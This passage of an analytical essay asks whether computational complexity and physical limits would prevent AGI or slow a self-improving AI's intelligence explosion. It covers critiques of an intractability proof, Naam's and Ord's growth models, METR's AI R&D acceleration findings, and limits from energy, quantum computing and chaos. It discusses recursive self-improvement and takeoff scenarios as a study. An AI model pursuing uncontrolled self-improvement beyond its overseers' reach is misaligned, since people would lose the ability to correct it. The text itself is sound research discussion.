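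Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. If an AI seems very human-like, they argue, people haven't tested it critically enough. They also rule out building language, perception and reasoning separately and then combining them, because that would be a tractable way to build the whole, and they argue that no such way exists.

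### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the proof's claim is about samples of human behaviour, but its reduction gives Ingenia's method samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which could be encrypted bits. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on encrypted bits. It then could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction would disappear.

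He notes that the same proof would imply that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection labelled by what they depict, which neural networks were doing well by 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which only requires comparing the average to one number. The proof does establish that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

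Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete. The four-clause formula in the first section is an instance of satisfiability, and we solved it by hand.

Van Rooij et al. argue that perfect data and a low standard make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, so the real task must be at least as hard. But allowing arbitrary data makes Ingenia's task harder in another way, so the theorem doesn't show that the real task is at least as hard. Van Rooij et al. do restrict the data to what a computer could generate in polynomial time, but Guerzhoy answers that this excludes too little, since a computer can generate encrypted bits quickly.

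One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so samples of human behaviour would include some unlearnable data. If someone encrypts messages by hand with a secret key, no learner can predict the encrypted text. But another person couldn't predict it either, so an AI that failed to do so wouldn't be less human-like. If the samples included the key and the written steps, the learning problem could become much easier.

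Members of the team have continued to cite the theorem. To apply it to people, they would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that this behaviour is hard to learn, and nobody has either. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning from human behaviour is tractable.

### Was evolution lucky?

If making a mind is intractable, it is puzzling that evolution made one. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that people who believe physical processes can't tractably produce human-level language must accept either that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. A simpler response is to doubt that the task was intractable. The Ingenia theorem also doesn't apply directly to evolution, because evolution only had to produce organisms that reproduced, not match a given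 set of behaviours.

The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* instead accepts the unlikely event. Its measure of a program's complexity is the smallest sum of length in bits and logarithm of running time among all programs that could output that program. If the complexity is 300, a systematic search through all programs takes roughly 2^300 steps to produce the one we want. The post conjectures that programs for general intelligence have high complexity.

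One commenter objected that a random string also scores high on such measures but is easy to produce by tossing coins, because any random string will do. How hard it is to find a mind therefore depends on how rare working minds are among programs, not on how complex any one mind is.

Whether building a superintelligence is intractable also depends on whether partial solutions are useful. Perhaps 10^40 cells have ever lived on Earth. If each had tried one random string, we would expect them to have found a particular string of about 133 bits, or about 66 letters of DNA. Evolution has to rely on luck where half a solution is worthless, but it has produced far longer useful sequences because it keeps small improvements, much as gradient descent does.

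Even if evolution needed luck to find intelligence, that luck would happen somewhere in a large enough universe, and anyone wondering about it would live there. So our existence is poor evidence that intelligence was easy to find. The post suggests that human intelligence has a hard part, which appeared by chance in a chimp-like ancestor, and an easy part, which natural selection then improved quickly.

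If a step usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in the available period on the rare planets where it happens in time. Its coming right after another trait that intelligence needed would therefore be evidence against luck. The post's best candidate for such a trait is hands. By its estimates, hands appeared 100 million years ago and Earth will have trees for another 600 million years. A step equally likely to happen at any point in those 700 million years has a one in seven chance of happening in the first 100 million, so the timing is only weak evidence against luck. The post's author later called its treatment of such selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified".

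Other animals provide better evidence. Crows and octopuses solve puzzles, although their last common ancestor with humans had at most a very simple brain. Humans could have existed to ask this question even if octopuses had never become intelligent, so the abilities they share with us probably didn't need extraordinary luck to evolve. Human language has no such parallel, so it could still have needed that luck.

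Another test is whether engineers can create general intelligence from scratch. The post predicts that nobody will do so soon, and that going beyond the human level will require reverse engineering the brain. Decades of failure with ever larger computers would support this. It would count against the prediction if several teams succeeded without copying the brain, because they couldn't all have succeeded by luck.

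### What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

Several companies have separately trained highly capable general models, which would be very unlikely if training one required an astronomically lucky search.

However, these models learned from text that humans wrote. Evolution might have found the hard part of intelligence by luck, and the models might then have picked it up from our writing, without anyone having to study the brain. Their success therefore refutes the post's prediction about engineering more clearly than its account of evolution. A system that became generally intelligent without any human data would be much stronger evidence that the original search for intelligence is tractable. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned without human data in 2017, but only to play chess, shogi and Go.

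Learning from human text is the relevant test for the Ingenia theorem. We can treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the behaviour. With 100,000 possible tokens, a random guess matches the writer's choice once in 100,000 tries, while good language models match it roughly a third to a half of the time. So on written text, AI systems easily beat the low standard that van Rooij and colleagues said they would fail to meet.

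This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns arbitrary data and what happens as n grows. It also doesn't show that the models are human-like in every situation. A model that scores highly on tests, and even proves theorems no person could, can still make mistakes that no person would. Van Rooij and her co-authors could be right that careful testing will keep finding such differences.

However, a superintelligence only has to do better than people at cognitive tasks. It doesn't have to be human-like, and it can learn from sources other than samples of what people do. For example, training can use problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce the methods that work. Even a repaired Ingenia theorem would not rule out this route to superintelligence. But nobody has proved that such training reaches superintelligence in polynomial time, and successes at today's sizes can't establish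 how the required computation grows at larger ones.

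## Whether rising difficulty would slow an AI that improves itself

Each improvement to an AI may take more work than the last. If the work grows fast enough, an AI that redesigns itself could nearly stop improving before it gets far beyond human ability, even if no single step is intractable.

### Naam's 70% figure

Ramez Naam published the best-known version of this argument in early 2014, in guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. He assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. His original wording, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, was that on that assumption an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

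We can reconstruct the figure by setting the team's intelligence at 1 and assuming that designing an AI of level I takes I² units of work. An AI of level 2 does two units of work in the time the team does one, which is enough to design an AI of level √2, or about 1.41. That is about 0.71 times its own level.

But by the same rule, the team's one unit of work would have produced an AI of level 1, not the level 2 in Naam's example. The example is consistent if level I takes I²/4 units. The AI's two units then produce a design of level √8, or about 2.83, which is 41% better than the AI itself.

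In the updated version of Naam's post, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an AI designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, the successor improves on that by only 19%, and the gains keep shrinking until intelligence has doubled overall. A model in which an AI of level I designs one of level 2√I gives nearly the same numbers if the first AI is at level 2, and progress stops at level 4.

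Naam concludes that this is "Not a takeoff." But an AI at level 4 would have four times the ability of the entire team of engineers, which sounds like a superintelligence. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a similar point, that the improvements don't have to go on forever, because what matters is how far above humans they end.

The stopping point also depends on two odd assumptions, that each AI has to design its successor from scratch and that each gets the same amount of time. At level 4, the AI needs all of its time to redesign itself, although *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that it could simply make a copy. If each AI had twice as long, progress would stop at level 8.

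### When improvements accumulate

Suppose instead that each AI starts from its own design and needs to do only the extra work. The table compares the two versions, with difficulty growing as the square of intelligence in both.

| Generations after the first AI | Level if each AI starts from scratch | Level if each AI builds on the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 5.08 |
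| 3 | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| 5 | 3.91 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 19.7 |

In the last column, the gain per generation settles at about 2. Intelligence grows steadily, though the percentage gains shrink.

For the general case, let the total work needed to reach level I be I^k, and let the AI do work at a rate cI, where c is a constant. Raising the level by a small amount dI takes k × I^(k−1) × dI units of work, and in a short time dt the AI does cI × dt units. Setting these equal gives

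dI/dt = (c/k) × I^(2−k)

If k is 1, the rate of growth is proportional to I, so growth is exponential. The philosopher David Chalmers called a similar assumption the proportionality thesis. If k is 2, the rate of growth is constant, as in the last column of the table. If k is greater than 2, growth keeps slowing. If the work is exponential in I, the level rises roughly as the logarithm of time.

The next table shows how long an AI starting at level 1 would take to become 10 or 100 times as intelligent if the first doubling takes one year.

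| Total work to reach level I | Years to level 10 | Years to level 100 |
|---|---|---|
| I^0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| I | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| I^1.5 | 5.2 | 22 |
| I² | 9 | 99 |
| I³ | 33 | 3,333 |
| e^I | 814 | 9 × 10^40 |

All but the last row have polynomial difficulty, yet the outcomes range from an explosion to a wait of thousands of years. The most important threshold here is k = 1, which has no special significance in complexity theory. So Naam can be right that self-improvement would be slow even if every problem the AI must solve is in P.

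In every row, the AI can eventually reach any level, because each level takes a finite amount of work and the AI never stops working. But in the bottom row, where difficulty grows exponentially, the higher levels take so long that this matters little in practice. Bowyer guessed that general intelligence is exponentially hard in this way, including the kind a crow uses when it bends a wire to hook a nut out of a bottle.

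The table also assumes that the AI never gets more computers. If its computing power doubles every year and its rate of work rises in proportion, growth at k = 2 becomes exponential again. With exponential difficulty, the level rises by roughly 0.7 a year instead of stalling. Computers cost money and use electricity, so an AI can't count on doubling its computing power indefinitely, but AI companies have been adding computing power quickly.

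*The Curve of Capability*, an older forum post, argues that every significant step in capability takes a doubling of resources, and cites the growth of brains from worms with hundreds of neurons to vertebrates with billions. *Complexity no Bar to AI* largely accepts this pattern. A cat has about 760 million neurons, around 11 times as many as a mouse, but doesn't seem 11 times as good at catching mice. Yet humans, with only 113 times as many neurons as cats, have been to the moon. Animals can therefore differ enormously in what they can do even when returns per neuron diminish.

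### Walsh's complexity argument and Yampolskiy's reply

The AI researcher Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six reasons for this doubt. One is computational complexity, which he argues even exponential improvement cannot overcome.

The claim that rising difficulty would slow an AI that improves itself is partly right. If an AI's speed doubles every year and its algorithm takes 2^n steps, the problem size n it can handle in a given time grows by only one a year. If the algorithm takes n! steps (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), going from n = 100 to n = 101 takes almost seven years.

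Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory is about the worst case and that AI mostly relies on heuristics. He answers that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence couldn't find good approximate solutions to some classes of problem. Hardness results for approximation support this second claim. But he doesn't show that an AI has to solve any of these problems to improve itself.

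In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy replies that superintelligence doesn't require solving undecidable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. That seems correct. He also suggests that quantum computers, or machines more powerful than any Turing machine, could get around the limits. This is much less convincing, since nobody knows a quantum algorithm that solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time, and nobody has shown how to build a machine more powerful than a Turing machine.

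Yampolskiy had argued earlier that if P ≠ NP, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that better approximations will come from more hardware instead of more intelligence. The test of SAT solvers by Fichte and colleagues contradicts the second claim, because better software improved performance more than faster computers did.

Walsh and Yampolskiy also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh points out that if each generation gains half as much as the one before, an AI could improve itself infinitely often without getting past twice its original intelligence. Yampolskiy answers with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms shrink but whose total grows without limit. The total grows slowly, passing 10 after 12,367 terms and 20 only after about 272 million. Both examples are correct arithmetic, but neither is evidence that an AI's gains would follow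 that sequence.

Walsh put more weight on a different objection, that being good at a task is not the same as being good at getting better at it. In 2016 he could say that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech but no better at improving deep learning. Ten years later AI systems do a good deal of AI research, so this objection has weakened more than the others.

### Hard problems inside chips and compilers

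Särelä's suspicion that self-improvement would be an AI's first NP-hard problem has concrete support. Better chips and more efficient code would make an AI run faster, and designing either one involves NP-hard problems.

One of them comes up in managing a processor's fastest memory, a small number of slots called registers that hold the values the processor is working on. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, has to decide which value goes in which register. Two values can share a register only if the program never needs both at once. We can draw each value as a point and join two points if their values can't share a register. Assigning registers then means colouring the points, with one colour for each register, so that no two joined points have the same colour.

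Deciding whether such a colouring exists is NP-complete when there are three or more colours. In 1981 Gregory Chaitin and colleagues at IBM showed that any network of points can arise from some program, so compilers can't rely on the networks being easy to colour.

Compilers don't need to find the best colouring. They use a fast heuristic, and when it runs out of colours, they move a value into slower memory, which makes the program run slightly slower. In the mid-2000s, several groups found that if a compiler first rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value in only one place, the resulting networks can be coloured in polynomial time. Choosing which values to move so that the program slows down least is still NP-hard.

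Chip layout is similar. Placing components to minimize total wire length is NP-hard. Suppose an AI's heuristic always produces wiring 5% longer than the shortest possible. The loss wouldn't build up over generations, because each layout is measured against the best one for that chip. This kind of hardness makes each design slightly worse, but Naam's argument depends on the work growing from one design to the next.

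### The time each improvement takes

Recent models of self-improvement borrow from growth economics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) starts from a common equation in which an AI's capability A grows at a rate proportional to A^r. This is the equation derived above, with r equal to 2 − k. Growth is exponential when r is 1. When r is greater than 1, capability in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the row for I^0.5, that date comes after about 3.4 years.

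The economists' version separates two ways in which research gets less productive. Doubling the number of researchers may produce less than double the output, because they duplicate one another's work, so their number is raised to a power λ of at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as A rises, and the exponent β measures how much harder. If A is the efficiency of AI researchers running on a fixed stock of computers, research labour is proportional to A, and r is 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. The I^k model is the case where λ is 1 and β is k.

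Ord thinks such equations make a singularity look too easy, because they treat improvement as continuous, when an AI has to finish one round of improvement before it can use the results. He compares this to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker, where the feedback gets louder in steps, about one every tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to cross the gap.

He calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can't reach infinity. A singularity requires the rounds to get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely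 many doublings would take four years in total.

Real rounds vary a lot in length. Ord's examples range from decades for replacing today's chip-printing technology, to months for a better way of training models from scratch, to seconds for changes to the software around a model. He doubts that the fastest rounds can achieve much alone. An AI could rewrite the software around itself every few seconds, but the gains would probably run out quickly if the model inside never changed.

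He finds it plausible that progress would first speed up as AI shortens the rounds, then become a very fast exponential once they can't get much shorter, and finally level off. In the middle stage, the time it takes to train a model or build a factory limits the pace, and a polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT wouldn't remove that limit. Progress still wouldn't be slow by ordinary standards, since running research ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year.

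Ord notes that diminishing returns alone can't halt growth in the economists' models, but only because those models use simple powers of A. If reaching level I took I/(10 − I) units of work, for example, an AI's progress would level off as it approached level 10, which no finite amount of work would reach. The I^k model has no ceiling because of how it assumes difficulty rises, and the real curve could be different.

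He lists many possible ceilings. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unfair game, and might find some predictions intractable. Computers in the solar system can draw power from only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. Silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, and neural networks far short of the best possible algorithms. Training data may lack what an AI needs to learn some skills. Flaws in the first AI might also stop self-improvement before it reaches any of these ceilings. Computational hardness is most relevant to the ceiling on ideal reasoning, which an AI would probably reach last.

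### What "twice as intelligent" means

All these equations need a number for intelligence, and the answer to whether difficulty grows polynomially or exponentially depends on which number we choose.

Chess strength is measured on a well-defined scale called Elo, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 50 points to a chess program's rating. The computing power needed then grows exponentially with the rating. But 50 points multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.33, so if we measure the same program's strength by those odds, the computing power needed grows as strength to the power 2.4, which is polynomial.

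Ord uses Elo to make the corresponding point about growth, that the same progress in chess is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of scale. For instance, if capability grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But the value of k does depend on the scale, and so does the difference between the last two rows of the table above.

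In a follow-up post, Naam set the scale by defining intelligence as the ability to do AI research. A level 2 AI then does this research twice as fast, which makes k meaningful and perhaps measurable. But k still isn't a complexity class, because no known theorem connects input length to the speed of AI research.

### How performance rises with computing power

The best-known measurements of diminishing returns in AI are scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls as a power of the amount of computation used to train it, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times more computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times more.

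Equivalently, the computing power needed grows as the 20th power of one over the loss. This growth is polynomial but very steep. Yet the models that companies built by following this curve went from writing passable paragraphs to proving theorems. The size of a drop in loss therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much the improvement is worth.

### Estimates of returns to research

Naam's favourite example of self-improvement was Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and many processors to design better processors. He observed that this feedback had produced steady doublings but no takeoff.

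The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Density rose a few million-fold over that period, so the effort per doubling grew only as about the 0.2 power of density. In the I^k model, that means k is about 0.2, well below 1 and so in the range where the model predicts an explosion. There was no explosion because a chip with twice as many transistors didn't make Intel's engineers work twice as fast. If AI systems running on the chips did all the work, doubling the transistors might double their speed, though the factories would still take years to build.

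The usual measure for AI software, 1/k, is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If it is above 1, better software speeds up research enough that each doubling comes faster than the last, even on a fixed set of computers. The forum post *the ai explosion might never happen* quotes the name "software singularity" for this outcome and "software fizzle" for the one in which doublings keep slowing. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who model AI progress, estimated a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. That range, which is about 0.3 to 2.5 in terms of k, includes both outcomes.

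Better evidence may be coming from inside AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by moving their forecasts for an AI that outperforms all human AI researchers to 2027.

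Outsiders can't check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the evidence METR saw often had several plausible interpretations.

The assessment is also better evidence that AI speeds up research than that the speed-up will reinforce itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Only the third stage is affected by ideas getting harder to find. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. But he still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will later hold back the second, and he calls an intelligence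 explosion "far from inevitable".

### METR's time horizons

METR is better known for measuring how long a task AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's earlier plot showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

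The growth rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Exponential growth in task length may be compatible with steeply rising difficulty, because a model could complete longer tasks just by making fewer mistakes. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. A one-hour horizon then means a 50% chance of failure per hour, and a 24-hour horizon means about 2.8%. Once the rate of mistakes is low, halving it roughly doubles the horizon. Ord argues that the horizon could even become infinite if a model became perfectly reliable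 at this kind of task, without being as intelligent as a person in other ways.

The inputs have also been growing. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, linked the faster growth to companies devoting an increasing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 once that share was large. The November update still showed exponential gains on some kinds of task. But the I^k model at k = 2 predicts exponential progress when inputs grow exponentially, so the trend doesn't show that difficulty is rising slowly.

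Naam returns to the subject in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares METR-style estimates of time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates for matching models were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models in September, an extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data suggested about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Real requests can include tasks that nobody could complete, which would make the internal figures too low, but a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that a time horizon applies to work in general.

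METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. No program can check the answers to either task, so it is hard to train a model on them by trial and error. Neither task involves an enormous search through combinations, so if research stalls on tasks like these, complexity theory would have little to do with it.

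### Whether the data could reveal a hard problem

If self-improvement did depend on a problem that takes exponential time, it would be difficult to tell from these measurements. For example, the total work needed to reach level I might be proportional to I^5.25 or to e^(I/2). Between levels 10 and 12, the work grows by a factor of 2.60 under the first rule and 2.72 under the second, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell them apart. But reaching level 100 takes about 180,000 times as much work as reaching level 10 under the first rule, and about 3 × 10^19 times as much under the second.

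Ord similarly concludes that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole curve of returns, so measurements over a limited range can't confirm a singularity or rule one out. They are still some evidence, particularly if they agree over several years.

The choice of tasks is another problem. METR measures or estimates how long people take to do its tasks, so most of them are tasks that people can do. A person can't finish a large search through 2^n possibilities in a lifetime. A benchmark built from human work will therefore contain few instances of the problems that worried Särelä, and a model's score could rise for years without the model having to solve one.

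To find out whether hard problems are slowing AI research, we would have to measure its individual steps. For chip layout or compiler optimisation, we can make the input larger and record how the time to reach a given quality grows, as researchers do with SAT solvers. If a step like that took up a growing share of the time between one AI and the next, and accepting a slightly worse answer didn't help, that would be good evidence that computational complexity was limiting the speed of improvement.

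## Limits that no better algorithm removes

Even with a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, a superintelligence would need energy, rely on imperfect measurements, and lack any fact that nobody had yet observed. Some questions would still have no algorithm. Ord includes several of these limits in his list of ceilings on self-improvement, but they differ a lot in how much they would restrain a superintelligence.

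### Energy and speed

A computer works by changing its physical state, and quantum mechanics limits how quickly it can do that. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second, where the constant ħ is about 10^-34 joule-seconds. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies this to a one-kilogram computer that could use all the energy in its mass, and finds that it could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then runs more slowly.

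Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* makes a similar calculation for all the matter within the distance that light could have travelled since the big bang. Dividing the energy of that matter by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by the age of the universe gives about 10^120 operations so far.

That is about 2^399. If the observable universe had spent its entire history testing assignments of a logical formula, one per operation, it could have tested them all only for formulas with up to about 400 variables. In Lloyd's model the total grows as the square of the universe's age, so a universe twice as old could handle only two more variables.

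This is a limit on brute force. With the same number of steps, Schöning's randomized algorithm for 3-SAT would reach about 960 variables, and SAT solvers already handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. If 3-SAT had an n^3 algorithm, P would equal NP, and 10^120 steps would be enough for an input of length 10^40.

Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) reports that a modern transistor uses about 10^-16 joules per operation, roughly 35,000 times that minimum. Reducing energy use to the minimum would let an exhaustive search on the same power supply handle only 15 more variables.

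For most other work, a 35,000-fold saving would be enormous. Much of it would have to come from moving data less. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that a 16-bit arithmetic operation uses about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching a single bit from main memory uses about 5 picojoules.

Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that destroy information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without such operations. But real machines make errors, and Reilly and Lloyd point out that correcting them means getting rid of unwanted bits, which again takes energy.

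These limits are far above the human level. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at Landauer's minimum is enough for 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. Even if every arithmetic operation erased a thousand bits, a 20-watt computer working at that minimum could run 700 times as fast as the highest estimate of the brain's speed that Hutter cites.

### Quantum computers

Lloyd's limits cover quantum computers too, but a quantum computer can sometimes achieve more with each operation. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that searches N candidates in about √N steps. Each candidate has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability that a measurement will find that candidate. All the amplitudes start at 1/√N. Each step raises the right candidate's amplitude by about 2/√N at first, so after roughly √N steps a measurement will almost certainly find it.

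The table shows roughly how many variables a 3-SAT formula can have for each method to solve it, if every operation tests one candidate.

| Computer | Exhaustive search | Schöning's algorithm | Grover's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 operations a second for a year | 85 | 205 | 170 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer for a year | 195 | 465 | 385 |
| The observable universe so far | 400 | 960 | 800 |

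The first row overstates what Grover's algorithm could do, because quantum operations are much slower than ordinary ones when the machine has to correct errors. A quantum computer that tested a million candidates a second would reach about 90 variables in a year, barely more than the ordinary supercomputer.

Bennett and three colleagues proved that a quantum algorithm that can only test candidates needs at least about √N tests to search N of them. The limit is on the number of tests, so it would hold even if P equalled NP. It doesn't apply to an algorithm that reads the formula and exploits its structure.

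The largest known quantum speed-ups rely on structure in the problem. Peter Shor's method for factoring numbers, for example, depends on finding a repeating pattern. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture which implies that such speed-ups require some kind of structure. It concerns algorithms that answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of hidden bits by looking some of them up. If the conjecture holds, an ordinary algorithm can match a quantum one on most strings with only polynomially more look-ups.

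Turturean (2026) published *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* in November. An unreleased Anthropic model produced the proof, which has a Lean formalization. If a quantum algorithm makes T look-ups, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the hidden bits, of degree at most 2T. Turturean shows that if such a polynomial varies much from string to string, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. For a fixed amount of variation, this influence is at least a constant divided by the sixth power of the degree. *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), an exposition, describes an earlier general result in which the guaranteed influence shrank exponentially with the degree.

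An ordinary algorithm can therefore look up the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat with the resulting polynomial until the remaining bits hardly matter. It needs at most (4T)^8 × ε^-14 × δ^-8 look-ups to get within ε of the quantum algorithm's probability on all but a fraction δ of strings.

With T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, that comes to about 6.6 × 10^34. The theorem therefore does not rule out a very large practical advantage, even on the problems it covers.

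It also covers only some problems. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, it has no effect on Shor's algorithm or on quantum simulations of physics and chemistry. Even when the input is random bits, it applies only to yes-or-no questions, and in 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found an exponential quantum speed-up for a search problem. A superintelligence would probably care more about the speed-ups it doesn't rule out, since simulating chemistry could help a superintelligence design drugs and materials.

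### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecast starts with an error e₀ that grows to e₀ × e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the growth rate. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some tolerance a. Setting e₀ × e^(λT) equal to a and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(a / e₀)

A small error that grows exponentially at rate λ doubles every (ln 2)/λ. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reports that small differences doubled about once a day in GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. Suppose our temperature readings are off by 0.01 degrees and an error of 5 degrees makes a forecast useless. At that rate, the forecast lasts about nine days, because nine doublings multiply the error by 512. Readings a thousand times more accurate would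 allow only ten more doublings, which would extend the forecast by about ten days.

Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can magnify it until it changes events we can see. A faster algorithm can't recover information that the measurements never contained. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that chaos therefore puts a low limit on some abilities, however intelligent the system.

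For weather, the formula may even overstate the gain from better measurements. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the smallest errors grow fastest in physics-based weather models. Each improvement in measurement then extends the forecast by less than the one before. If every tenfold improvement added half as much time as the previous one, even perfect measurements would add only twice as much time as the first improvement did. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

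They doubt that the limit is really about two weeks, though. For dates throughout 2020, they searched for the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast its best forecasts, and the longest-running stayed useful for about 27 days. The search used the weather that followed, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. Some of the improvement came from offsetting GraphCast's mistakes. The new starting conditions cut its error four days ahead by 62%, but that of a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%.

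AI has already overcome one supposed limit on forecasting. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that learning to forecast from past weather alone would take about 10^30 years of records. Today's AI models learned from about 40 years and beat the best physics-based models on many measures. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the AI models succeed because they learn how small, fast motions usually affect large weather patterns, without tracking those motions and their fast-growing errors. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves one hour at a time.

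Weather forecasts are still improving, but only by hours at a time. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report that Google's latest model gains about six hours of lead time over one published a little more than a year earlier, which is faster than the traditional rate of a day per decade. Updating the forecast from satellite images every hour instead of every six hours added another two to three hours for rain.

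Forecasters can still predict averages and probabilities beyond the horizon. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), an announcement from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes an AI model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead, although most of the information in the starting conditions is lost after about two. In late November the model predicted that Christmas week would probably be about one degree warmer than normal across most of Europe. That could help an energy company plan, but it couldn't be used to work out the weather on a particular day.

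### Steering what you can't predict

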